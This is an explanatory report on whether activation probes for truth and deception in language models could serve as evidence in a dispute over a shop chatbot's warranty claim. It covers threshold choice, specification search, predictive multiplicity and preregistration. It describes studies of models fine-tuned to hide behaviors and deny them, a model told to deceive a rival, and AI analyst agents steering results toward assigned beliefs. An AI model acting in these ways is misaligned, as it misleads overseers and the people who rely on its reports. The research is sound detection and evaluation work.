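Suppose a model represents whether a city and a country are associated (*A* = 1 if they are, −1 if they aren't) and whether the sentence contains "not" (*N* = −1 if it does, 1 if it doesn't), but doesn't represent truth. A statement is true exactly when *A* and *N* are equal. No weighted sum of *A* and *N* sorts all four cases correctly, but |*A* + *N*| − |*A* − *N*| does, because it is 2 for every true statement and −2 for every false one. A network with four units can compute it.

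The neural network probe would classify the sentences perfectly, but it would have computed their truth itself from two other properties. This is a serious objection to using such a probe's verdict as evidence of what a model represented. To check for a related problem, researchers sometimes train the same probe on random labels and measure how much it can learn when the labels don't depend on the property being studied.

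Neural networks have had little advantage over linear probes. *How Context Shapes Truth* compares four probe types on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters: logistic regression, the difference of means, a small neural network and a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin. Logistic regression and the support vector machine were the most accurate, the difference of means did reasonably well, and the neural network was weaker. The network may have had too little training data, since the datasets contained only about 500 to 1,700 statements before filtering, and a fifth were held out for testing.

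A much larger study suggests that more data doesn't help much either. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, replaced a linear probe with networks of 16, 64 and 256 units and trained them on a million labeled statements. The average AUROC across 13 models fell by 0.003, 0.004 and 0.001. They did not run a test with random labels, but this matters less because the larger probes did not improve the average AUROC.

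### How the number of labels changes the better probe

Wu and Wei mainly wanted to predict how well a probe will work before anyone trains it. They built six datasets, covering truth, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). Each dataset consists of closely matched pairs. The truth dataset, for example, pairs the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" with a false version that names the Marine Corps. The matching makes it hard for a probe to succeed by recognizing words. On 14 public safety datasets, by contrast, a classifier that used only words, not activations, had AUROCs of 0.70 to 1.00.

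Researchers trained two kinds of probe on 20 models from five families, using ten training set sizes from 32 to a million labels. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one token at one layer. The all-layer probe reads every layer at every token, smooths the token scores and takes the maximum. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

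The better probe depended on the number of labels. On the truth task with Qwen2.5-32B, the last-token probe did better below about 9,100 labels, and the all-layer probe did better above that. With 32 labels, the last-token probe's lead in AUROC reached 0.28 on the 72-billion-parameter model. With a million labels, the all-layer probe led by 0.08 on the smallest model and by less than 0.005 on the two largest.

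The all-layer probe's results roughly follow a formula. Let *E* be 1 − AUROC, *N* the model's size in billions of parameters and *D* the number of labels. Then

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) · *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*)

*E*(*N*) is the lowest error the probe can reach on a model of size *N*, and *B* is a constant fitted for each task and model family. With no labels, the error is 0.5 (chance), and it falls toward *E*(*N*) as the number of labels grows. On the truth task in Qwen2.5, *E*(*N*) is about 0.147 × *N*<sup>−0.216</sup> and *B* is about 3,400. For the 7-billion-parameter model with 10,000 labels, this gives an error of 0.14, or an AUROC of 0.86. The last-token probe follows a similar formula with one more constant.

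No single rule about labels picks the better probe everywhere. Wu and Wei randomly drew 200 combinations of model and number of labels across the six tasks. Always choosing the all-layer probe gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, in 61 percent of cases. Switching to the all-layer probe at 10,000 labels did so in 68 percent, and choosing with formulas fitted to smaller models did so in 82 percent.

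Natarajan and colleagues trained their deception probes on about 200 facts, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used more than 160,000 transcripts. In the warranty case, an expert with a dataset as small as the first would have good reason to choose the last-token probe, while another with a dataset as large as the second would have good reason to choose the all-layer probe. The dataset size at which the all-layer probe becomes the better choice is also uncertain for the shop's chatbot, because Wu and Wei compared the two probes only on base models, before any training to act as an assistant. They also tried the last-token probe on some assistant versions, and its errors were lower than the formulas for base models predicted.

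The comparison also can't isolate the effect of probe type, because the two probes differ in the layers and tokens they read, how they are trained and how many weights they have. The appendix separates some of these differences. With the last-token probe, the best layer for the truth task was between 64 and 80 percent of the way through all seven Qwen2.5 models. Bao and colleagues read Llama models much earlier, at 40 percent. The difference may come from the model family, or from the token, since Wu and Wei read a formatting token that follows the statement. A rule such as "read the layer 40 percent of the way through" may therefore not work when the rest of the probe changes.

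Extensive tuning also has limits. *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, searched extensively over layers, three probe types and their settings, but its best single-layer detector for the large open model GLM 5.1 had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91.

### Rules for setting the threshold

A trained probe gives the disputed statement a score, and the expert still has to decide which scores count as "false" or "deceptive". In the examples below, a higher score means a reply looks more deceptive.

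Suppose that a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for honest replies and 2 for deceptive ones. The probe's AUROC is then 0.92. The disputed reply scores 1.9. The table applies four rules, three of which resemble those in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a paper on probes that detect a model's errors. Youden's rule sets the threshold where the share of deceptive replies flagged most exceeds the share of honest ones flagged.

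| Rule | Threshold | Deceptive replies flagged | Honest replies flagged | Disputed reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times Youden's threshold | 0.7 | 90% | 24% | Flagged |
| Youden's threshold | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | Flagged |
| 5% false alarms | 1.645 | 64% | 5% | Flagged |
| 1% false alarms | 2.326 | 37% | 1% | Not flagged |

Each of these rules can be reasonable, depending on how the probe is used. A company that screens millions of replies for human review might accept many false alarms, while someone who wants to accuse a shop of deploying a deceptive chatbot should accept very few. The choice of rule matters less when the probe is very accurate. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, the 1 percent threshold and Youden's threshold were nearly equal on runs where the probe separated the two groups very well.

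Other threshold rules make assumptions that are easier to miss. When Marks and Tegmark tested how well models judge statements from a prompt alone, they set the threshold so that half of the statements counted as true. This makes sense for a balanced dataset, but it would be hard to defend for a shop's replies to customers. They also center the activations by subtracting the dataset's average before applying their probes. The position of a threshold of 0 then depends on which statements went into the average, even though using 0 does not look like a choice. To test a single disputed statement, the expert has to supply the statements for that average.

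The problem remains when scores are converted to probabilities. Bao and colleagues converted their support vector machine's scores with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from scores to probabilities on labeled examples, so the resulting probabilities are only as relevant as those examples. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* points out that without such a fit, a value of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't tell.

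### The text that defines a false alarm

A false-alarm rate always refers to a particular set of honest replies. If the controls have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold for 5 percent false alarms is 1.645, and the disputed reply, at 1.9, is flagged. If a different set of honest replies has a mean of 0.5 with the same standard deviation, the threshold becomes 2.145 and the same reply is not flagged, even though the two experts each allowed 5 percent false alarms on their own set.

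The customer's expert might take the controls from ordinary chat, as researchers often do in published work, while the shop's expert might take them from the chatbot's honest replies about warranties. If the honest warranty replies have the higher mean, the threshold from ordinary chat would flag almost 13 percent of them. This favors the shop's expert's choice of controls, because the relevant error is flagging an honest reply of the same kind as the disputed one. But someone would have to collect such replies and establish that they were honest.

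The expert would also need many controls. With 100 controls from the first population, the estimated 5 percent threshold would fall between about 1.2 and 2.1 in most samples because of random variation alone, so the verdict on a score of 1.9 could depend on which 100 replies the expert happened to collect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their threshold to give a 1 percent false-alarm rate on control chat unrelated to deception, taken from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. They reported that their probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses. *Did you lie?* could reproduce this performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the described method and the released code. The method scores each response by averaging the scores of its tokens, but the code calculated the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the control responses. With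 a threshold based on whole responses, the detection rate fell to 73.2 percent.

One possible explanation for the lower threshold, and the additional lies caught, is that short responses count for little when tokens are pooled. Suppose there are 97 control responses of 100 tokens each, all of which score below 1, and three one-token responses that score 3. Only 3 of the 9,703 tokens score 3, so the threshold for the top 1 percent of tokens is below 1. But 3 of the 100 responses score 3, so the threshold for the top 1 percent of responses is 3. This effect would have to outweigh an opposing one, since individual tokens usually vary more than averages, which tends to raise the threshold for pooled tokens.

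Correcting the threshold does not change the probe's weights, its score for any response or its AUROC, so someone who read only the AUROCs would not know that the threshold had changed.

A threshold set on one task can also fail on another. Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs so that each probe flagged 5 percent of 2,500 held-out honest transcripts, then applied the probes to their follow-up question about using an answer key. On several larger models, one probe flagged 53 to 97 percent of the lies and at most 7 percent of the honest answers, close to the intended 5 percent. On two smaller models, Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, the same probe and one other flagged 20 to 97 percent of the honest answers.

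### Why AUROC hides the threshold

Because AUROC uses no threshold, two probes can have the same AUROC but differ in how often their verdicts are right. *Did you lie?* fine-tuned models to have hidden behaviors and to deny them when asked, then tested several detectors with thresholds set at 1 percent on Alpaca. The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and the paper's own follow-up probe both had a median AUROC of 0.75, but the older probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, hardly better than guessing, while the newer one's was 0.65.

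Different thresholds alone could produce a gap of this size. If the scores of honest and deceptive replies are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 means that the two averages are about 0.95 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 1 percent of the honest replies catches only about 9 percent of the deceptive ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. A threshold halfway between the averages gives 0.68. The two real probes may also differ in other ways, but they would look equally good if judged only by their AUROCs.

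Reporting the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate would be more informative, provided researchers also name the controls. Wu and Wei found that their formulas also predict the share of positive cases a probe misses at a false-alarm rate of 1 or 0.1 percent, with errors of broadly similar size. So researchers can study this measure as systematically as AUROC.

### Allowing a verdict of "neither"

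The probes described so far have to sort every statement into one of two classes. If the chatbot's instructions had not mentioned water damage, a two-way probe would still have classified the warranty statement as true or false, even though the model might have had no basis for representing it as either.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* proposes a probe called sAwMIL that can also answer "neither". It defines a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if the knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and neither if it supports neither one enough. Training works as follows:

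1. Treat each sentence as a bag of tokens, because the researcher doesn't know which tokens carry the signal.
2. Train a support vector machine to find the tokens that best distinguish one class, such as true statements, from the rest.
3. Keep the highest-scoring tokens that belong to the part completing the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and train a second support vector machine on them.
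4. Do this separately for true, false and neither, and combine the three scores into probabilities.

The method then uses conformal prediction, which turns probabilities into a set of plausible labels. In a simple version, the researcher takes labeled statements not used in training and picks a cutoff so that the correct label's probability is above it for 90 percent of them. If the cutoff is 0.3, a statement with probabilities of 0.80 for true, 0.15 for false and 0.05 for neither gets the single label "true". A statement with 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 gets both "true" and "false", which means the probe's output is too uncertain to choose between them.

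The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label for at least 90 percent of statements on average, if they come from the same population as the labeled ones. Like a false-alarm rate, this guarantee doesn't carry over to a particular statement from a different population.

The researchers tested sAwMIL on 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters, with statements about city locations, medicines and word definitions. For the third class, "neither", they used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They also added a "neither" label to three two-way probes, assigned whenever conformal prediction did not leave exactly one of "true" and "false". These probes still often classified statements about invented things as true or false with high confidence. sAwMIL performed better and transferred better to other topics.

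The paper concludes that models represent truth and falsehood along different directions rather than at opposite ends of one. The evidence also fits a single truth axis combined with a second axis for whether the names in a statement are familiar. Suppose that true statements have activations of (1, 1), false ones (−1, 1) and statements about invented names (0, 0), where the first number represents truth and the second represents familiarity. The difference of means between true statements and the rest is then (1.5, 0.5), and between false statements and the rest it is (−1.5, 0.5). The cosine of the angle between these directions is −0.8, whereas exactly opposite directions would give −1. The third signal could therefore partly reflect unfamiliar names. The researchers say that their invented statements need further validation as a stand-in for what a model doesn't know.

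"Water damage" and "warranty" are familiar words, so it is unclear whether sAwMIL would detect that a model lacks information about a particular shop's terms. The third option could still decide the case, because the customer alleges that the model represented the statement as false. A verdict of "false" from a two-way probe would support that allegation, while a verdict of "neither" from a three-way probe would not. The three-way probe also adds choices, including how much support counts as enough, how many tokens to keep in training and what coverage to require from conformal prediction.

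## How far an expert could search for a wanted result

Suppose the customer's expert wants the verdict "false" for "The warranty covers water damage", although the chatbot represented the statement as true. If the first probe returns "true", the expert can try another layer, pooling rule, probe type, training set or threshold, and can cite a published precedent for most of these alternatives. The expert's chance of success depends partly on the number of alternatives, but mostly on how often they give different verdicts on the same statement.

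### Counting the specifications

The following menu uses only options of the kinds already described.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Every fourth layer of a 40-layer model | 10 |
| Pooling rule | Final token, mean, exact answer token, maximum, follow-up question | 5 |
| Probe type | Difference of means, linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression, small neural network | 4 |
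| Training set | City facts, city facts with negations, facts plus disobedient answers, instruction pairs, role-play, replies that repeat or contradict given information | 6 |
| Threshold | Youden's, 5% false alarms, 1% false alarms | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 3,600 specifications, which is only a rough count. Some combinations make little sense, because the replies in an instruction pair are identical and so have no answer token that separates honest from deceptive. But the menu leaves out other choices, such as the strength of the penalty in logistic regression. An expert who can also choose whether to replay the whole conversation or only the reply has 7,200 specifications.

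An expert who wants fewer probes to choose from could start with the eight published ones that von Klinski and colleagues compared. The expert could cite a paper in support of any of them, but the other side could also cite a published weakness, because each probe failed at least one of the study's three tests for confounders.

Let *p* be the chance that one specification gives the wrong verdict the expert wants. If *m* specifications err independently of one another, the chance that none of them gives that verdict is (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. The chance that at least one does is therefore

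1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>

With *p* = 0.05, the chance that at least one specification works is 64 percent for 20 specifications and 95 percent for 60, which is a sixtieth of the menu. An expert who tried specifications one at a time would need an average of 20 tries to find one that worked.

An expert would get a *p* of 0.05 by using thresholds that flag 5 percent of honest replies like the disputed one. If the expert set the thresholds on other material, *p* could be much higher. Some of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes had thresholds set this way and flagged at least 20 percent of the honest answers from two small models. With *p* = 0.2, 14 independent specifications would be enough for a 95 percent chance that at least one flags the reply.

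### Why 3,600 specifications are not 3,600 chances

Errors are correlated across real specifications because they all score the same statement using activations from the same model. If every specification misclassified the same 5 percent of statements, the search would succeed 5 percent of the time no matter how many specifications the expert tried.

The three thresholds are a simple example. If a high score means "false", any reply that scores above the highest threshold also scores above the other two. An expert who wants "false" needs only the lowest threshold, which leaves 1,200 scores to search rather than 3,600 verdicts.

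Choices of layer also overlap, some more than others. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts point in different directions in the early layers but resemble one another in the late ones. An expert choosing among ten late layers may therefore have few real alternatives, while one who can also choose early layers has more.

A large number of analyses can produce only a few distinct results. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, a study outside probing, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses to test. For the hypothesis about trading volume, the choice between measuring volume in dollars or in shares explained 95 percent of the variance in the agents' estimates. The middle half of all the estimates covered a range of 10.69 percentage points per year, but only 0.11 to 0.25 points among agents who had made the same choice, so the 150 analyses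 amounted to little more than two. But for the hypothesis about realized spreads (a measure of trading costs), the most important choice explained only 14 percent of the variance, so nobody can assume in advance that a large set of possible analyses will reduce to a few.

The formula should use the effective *m*, the number of independent specifications that would give the same chance of success. The table shows the effective *m* for an invented case in which each of 3,600 specifications flags 5 percent of honest replies. In this case, the scores are normally distributed, and every pair of specifications has the same correlation across honest replies.

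| Correlation between specifications | Chance that at least one flags an honest reply | Effective *m* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 100% | 3,600 |
| 0.5 | 89% | About 42 |
| 0.9 | 30% | About 7 |
| 0.99 | 10% | About 2 |
| 1 | 5% | 1 |

Even a weak correlation makes the effective *m* far smaller than 3,600, but at a correlation of 0.9 the expert still succeeds six times as often as someone who fixed one specification in advance. Published correlations may also overstate how closely probes agree. Two good probes both give high scores to deceptive replies and low scores to honest ones, so their scores correlate strongly across a mixed dataset even if they rank the honest replies differently.

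An expert, or better a neutral party, could estimate the effective *m* by running the whole menu on replies from the same chatbot that are known to be honest. Let *p* be the average share of these replies that a specification flags, and *P* the share that at least one specification flags. Then

effective *m* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For example, if the average specification flags 25 of 500 honest replies, and 150 of the 500 are flagged by at least one specification, the effective *m* is ln(0.7) / ln(0.95), or about 7. This estimate applies only to replies like those in the sample.

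Running every specification may be unnecessary. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set of models could closely reproduce a measure of conflicting predictions calculated from about two million decision trees. The small sets worked if they covered all the important sources of variation, including changes to the training data and to the model's settings. This finding would also help an expert searching for a particular verdict, because a few very different specifications are more useful for that than hundreds of similar ones, and two that reliably give opposite verdicts are enough.

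### Evidence that the choices matter little

Some evidence suggests that an expert would find few such opposites. The largest comparison of truth probes in this report is a 2024 blog post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, which covers about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, an older Meta model. It combines eight ways of finding a truth direction with 18 training datasets and ten layers, and tests every probe on all 18 datasets, which include product reviews, news topics, science questions and simple statements about cities.

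The main measure was recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. The best probe overall used the difference of means at layer 21 and had an average recovered accuracy of 92.8 percent, although its training data concerned only the topics of encyclopedia entries. When the researcher changed its layer, training data or method one at a time, many alternatives did nearly as well. The eight methods also differed little when averaged over all datasets and layers, except that linear discriminant analysis did worse on new datasets.

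This is good evidence that an expert who starts from a strong probe and changes one setting will usually get another strong probe. It is weaker evidence about other combinations of settings. Among probes from layer 13 onward, only 36 percent recovered more than 80 percent of accuracy. That isn't a demanding standard, because if the best probe trained on a dataset is right 95 percent of the time, one that recovers 80 percent of its accuracy is right 76 percent of the time. Before seeing the results, an expert could easily have justified choosing one of the weaker probes.

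Two of the five choices in the menu, token position and threshold, also played almost no part. The researcher always read the last token, and for most datasets checked only whether a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect answer to the same question, which requires no threshold. Testing the disputed statement this way would require choosing another statement to compare it with.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also seems to bring little benefit. *Character Information in Language Models* (November 2026) estimates the gain at 0.001 to 0.019, based on spelling probes at 12 layers of each of 16 models. The researchers split the words into three parts, chose a layer for each part using only the other two, and compared the results with those from choosing the layer on the same data used to report the result. The gap did not grow with model depth. The separation was imperfect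 because the probes used to choose a layer for one part had been trained on some of that part, but the researchers still treat 0.019 as a guide to how much layer selection could change their results.

One would expect a small inflation from a test of this size. With 800 examples and an accuracy of 80 percent, random variation in the examples gives the measured accuracy a standard error of about 0.014. Picking the highest of several similar layers usually can't add much more than one or two standard errors. Natarajan and colleagues found that choosing the best deception probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average AUROC by 0.108, but those probes suited different kinds of deception.

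None of this averaging protects the verdict on a single statement. An expert who wants a particular verdict chooses a layer that has respectable accuracy and gives that verdict, even if another layer is more accurate. Switching layers can change the verdict on that statement while barely lowering accuracy.

### Equally accurate classifiers and single cases

Researchers have studied this problem under the name predictive multiplicity, mostly in models that predict people's behavior. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example with four groups of 25 people. Each of four linear classifiers is wrong about a different group and right about the other three, so all four are 75 percent accurate, which is the best any linear classifier can do on these data. But any two of them disagree about half of the people, and someone free to choose among the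 four could get either verdict on anybody without losing accuracy.

Marx and colleagues define two measures over all models whose error rate is within a small tolerance ε of the best model's. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change by switching from the best model to a single competitor. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competitor. Ambiguity is more relevant to a dispute because it counts every case in which an expert could find a similarly accurate model that gives the other verdict.

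They then measured both on data about US defendants that journalists had collected to examine COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. A model only 1 percent less accurate than the best one differed from it on more than 17 percent of the predictions. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44 percent of the people.

High accuracy limits discrepancy. Two classifiers can give different answers only where one of them is wrong, so

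discrepancy ≤ 2*R* + ε

where *R* is the best model's error rate. If the best probe is wrong 5 percent of the time and the tolerance is 1 percentage point, a competitor can change at most 11 percent of the verdicts. For a probe that is wrong 31 percent of the time, like Bhandari and colleagues' main probe, the limit is 63 percent. The best truth probes therefore leave much less room than models of reoffending, provided that the disputed statement resembles the data on which someone measured their accuracy.

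Actual disagreement can also be well below the theoretical limit. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 similarly accurate scoring systems for predicting which prisoners in Catalonia would return to prison. The systems weighted the prisoners' characteristics quite differently, but two systems picked at random agreed about a random prisoner 91 percent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 percent of prisoners. They disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the decision boundary.

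This is encouraging, but the 91 percent figure describes a court that receives two randomly chosen analyses. An expert who can search all 78 systems could get either verdict for the roughly 30 percent of prisoners on whom the systems disagree. Singh and Castillo suggest that their systems may have agreed so often because they had to meet further requirements, such as never lowering a prisoner's risk score when a risk factor is added. Truth probes don't have to meet any comparable requirement.

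The number of similarly accurate models an expert could choose from is a poor guide to how often those models disagree. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) studied models that differ because of randomness in training, such as the order of examples. Ambiguity reached about 50 percent among models with similar accuracy. But on tabular data, the sources of randomness that produced the most models of similar accuracy did not produce the most disagreement.

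*The Truth Was Never Gone* provides an example of multiplicity in truth probes. In its experiment, Llama-3.1-8B received a secret number, 0 or 1, with instructions to reveal it to an ally but deceive a rival. The probes learned to predict the number using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true number is always the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe can succeed by tracking either one.

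The researcher tried many wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. For each of 14 wordings, the researcher trained a new probe and compared it with a fixed probe, trained once under a reference wording. Under one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. When both were tested on the same conversations with rivals, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. Their rankings were therefore almost opposite, and most of their verdicts would be too if each probe's threshold were near the middle of its scores.

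An expert could not have foreseen this by validating on honest conversations. Neither procedure always works better. Across the 14 wordings, the fixed probe scored at least 0.875, while the newly trained ones ranged from 0.080 to 1. But when the researcher applied other fixed probes to a task in which the model had to infer the number from a comparison, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes trained on that task reached 1.

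In the warranty case, one expert could train a probe under the shop's own instructions because they match the disputed conversation. Another could use a probe trained beforehand so that the shop's instructions can't influence what it learns. Both reasons are sound, and the menu of 3,600 options doesn't include this choice. But the experiment is only a rough guide to such a dispute, because it used an artificial game with one-character answers and measured rankings of whole datasets. Von Klinski and colleagues' comparison is promising for measuring disagreement about individual statements, because they ran all eight probes on the same 8,916 responses and released the responses and code.

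### Deliberate search, honest drift and selective reporting

An expert can arrive at a wanted verdict in three ways. In a deliberate search, they keep trying specifications until one produces that verdict. In honest drift, they make each decision in good faith, but the side they work for affects which results they find suspicious enough to recheck. It can be hard to tell search from drift when an expert repeats a test after an unfavorable result, as happened with a brain scan in *United States v. Semrau*. In selective reporting, the expert or their client obtains several results and discloses only the favorable one.

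The best-known evidence that forensic experts drift toward the side that hires them comes from Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard measures of risk, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The difference was larger on the measure that required more judgment. A probe analysis requires different skills, but it leaves at least as many decisions to the expert.

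Experiments with AI analysts can show how such drift develops, because researchers can record every analysis an agent tries. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave each agent one of four datasets and a question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The agent also received a short statement of belief on one side of the debate and an instruction to analyze the data rigorously. It then fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and chose one of the 100 to report. Twenty agents on each side analyzed each question.

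The reported results differed in the direction of the assigned beliefs on all four questions. For immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72 percent of the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analyzed the same data. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures so that they had no real relationship with people's attitudes. A gap of 0.008 remained, down from 0.020.

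The records show that the two sides got nearly identical results in the first round and moved apart as they decided what to try next. When a simple model showed that immigration slightly reduced support for welfare, an agent with anti-immigration beliefs accepted the result. An agent with pro-immigration beliefs attributed a similar result to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Either response would sound reasonable in a report. At the end, the agents also chose results that fitted their assigned beliefs better than the last round's average did.

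In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used four models to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible changed the agents' conclusions only modestly, while asking them to look for supporting results changed the conclusions far more. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher among agents encouraged to search aggressively than among those told that the hypothesis was implausible.

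The number of analyses may partly explain why the two studies' results differ, though the studies also used different models, questions and outcome measures. Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit 100 models before choosing one, so even an agent with no instruction to search had many results to choose from. If the number of analyses does matter, an expert who limits themselves to a few specifications is less able to drift toward a wanted result, whatever they believe.

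Reviewers of the final report may not notice either problem. In Miao and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses, and a majority of human reviewers approved 31 of a sample of 40. The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between the two sides. These reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis. Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor saw everything the agents had done and rejected 57 percent of the analyses by agents encouraged to search aggressively, compared with 21 percent for agents told the hypothesis was implausible. This suggests that a full record helps, although the aggressive searches were probably also easier to recognize than drift. The instructions still affected the conclusions after the auditor had removed the rejected analyses.

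Miao and colleagues also looked for signs of selection in the human teams' published results on immigration by comparing them with 4,392 analyses that agents had tried and a reviewer had passed. About 13.5 percent of the human results were as extreme as the most extreme 5 percent of the agents' results. This is consistent with selective reporting, but some of the excess could come from methods that the agents never tried. Gao and Xiao found that their agents explored a narrower range of methods than human researchers do.

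Selective reporting can happen even when every expert behaves well. If a customer's lawyers hire five experts who each fix one specification in advance, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly reaching "false", the lawyers have a 23 percent chance of getting at least one such report. They can then present only that expert. AI analysts make this much cheaper. Miao and colleagues' runs cost about $1.68 each, so 60 would cost about $100, although probing a large model would add computing costs. The chosen expert could honestly hand over a complete record of their own work without revealing the other analyses.

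## Preregistering a probe analysis

To preregister a probe analysis, the expert writes down the whole specification, files it somewhere that records the time, and only then runs the probe on the disputed statement, "The warranty covers water damage". The expert can't adjust the specification to fit a score they haven't seen. This protects well against changing the analysis in good faith after seeing the scores. For example, an expert who had registered the final token could not switch to "covers" after noticing a sharp drop there. Preregistration protects much less against an expert who tried different specifications on the statement before filing one.

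### What the plan must fix

*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed a short list of questions about data, parameter settings, measures and analysis. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) adds the exact model checkpoint, the word-for-word prompts, a history of pilot tests and a declaration that data collection has not begun. A preregistration for a probe analysis needs all of these and several more entries.

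| Entry | What to fix |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact checkpoint, numerical precision and software versions |
| Text | Every token to run through the model, including the shop's instructions, the chat template and any earlier reasoning |
| Training data | The labeled examples themselves, and the split into training and validation sets |
| Layer | A number, or a rule with its data, measure and tie-break |
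| Pooling rule | The tokens for training, the tokens for scoring and the method of combining them |
| Probe type | Fitting method, strength of any penalty and any rescaling of activations |
| Seeds | Every random seed, and what happens if seeds give different verdicts |
| Threshold | The rule, the reference replies and whether it applies to tokens or whole replies |
| Checks | Tests the probe must pass before it scores the disputed statement |
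| Outcomes | What each possible result will mean, including a failed check |
| Deviations | Who records changes, when, and how the report will present them |

Two seemingly trivial details have each changed published results: how earlier reasoning is handled, and whether thresholds apply to individual tokens or whole replies.

The preregistration should say what happens if a check fails. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of models that process video, required its frozen probe to reach an AUROC of at least 0.80 on a differently prompted version of the same examples. When a model fell short, the researchers kept the same threshold and reading position and excluded that model from the results. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a preregistered probe was supposed to read an intermediate value at the last token of the prompt. In its sanity check, the probe did no better than guessing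 the most common answer, so the researchers recorded the analysis as unscorable. In the warranty case, a failed check should likewise lead to no verdict, because a "true" reading from a broken probe is not evidence for the shop.

### A vague entry and its replacement

A plan might contain this entry:

> Layer: we will use the layer at which the probe performs best.

It leaves open which layers the expert will try, on what data, by what measure, and what happens if several do equally well. A precise version would be:

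> To choose the layer, we will train one probe at each of layers 8 to 32 on the 800 statements in the attached training file. We will calculate each probe's AUROC on the 400 replies in the attached validation file, half of which contain a negation. We will list all layers whose AUROC is within 0.005 of the highest and use the middle one, or the earlier of the two middle ones if the list has an even number of layers. We will record the layer number before running the disputed conversation through the model.

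The negated replies are there to rule out layers where the probe ranks negations backwards.

People find this level of detail hard at first. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, watched six doctoral students use a registration form while predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Some students treated the form as a place to mention options they might try. One considered registering two ways of filling in missing answers, and another named a method for reducing the number of variables without saying how it would work. A third forgot to set a random seed. The sessions lasted only 90 minutes and the students were new to the form, so an experienced researcher would probably do better.

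Their form has two stages, which suit a probe well. The researcher files the first before training any model, to fix the question, the data and the measure of success. The researcher files the second after validation but before the final test, to record the finished model and any changes to the first plan. For a probe, the second filing could contain the chosen layer, the weights and the numerical threshold. The expert then has no choices left to make, and reaches the verdict by running the registered text, calculating one score and comparing it with the threshold.

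### When the code is missing

A written rule is of little use if nobody can check that the researchers followed it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, trained probes to read which word a prompt had paired with a given name, and tracked the probes' accuracy during the model's training. For the OLMo-2 models, they released summary results but not the code that generated them. In the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy rises over 17 checkpoints to 1.58 times the rate expected from guessing among the words in the prompt, but readers can't tell whether the researchers chose the layer using separate validation data or the test data.

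The worry is realistic. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded an older analysis of another model family, Pythia, because it had chosen its best layer by test accuracy. They also disclosed that the program was missing and treated the OLMo-2 results as descriptive. An opposing expert who received only a table of probe scores would be in the same position as their readers, even if the registered plan contained a good layer rule.

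The plan should therefore include the scripts. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), for example, locked its scripts by listing a SHA256 hash for each one, a fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The analysis stops if a file no longer matches its hash. The researchers also kept the test data sealed until they had frozen the plan. The time stamp should come from an independent registry, since people can set any date in their own code repositories.

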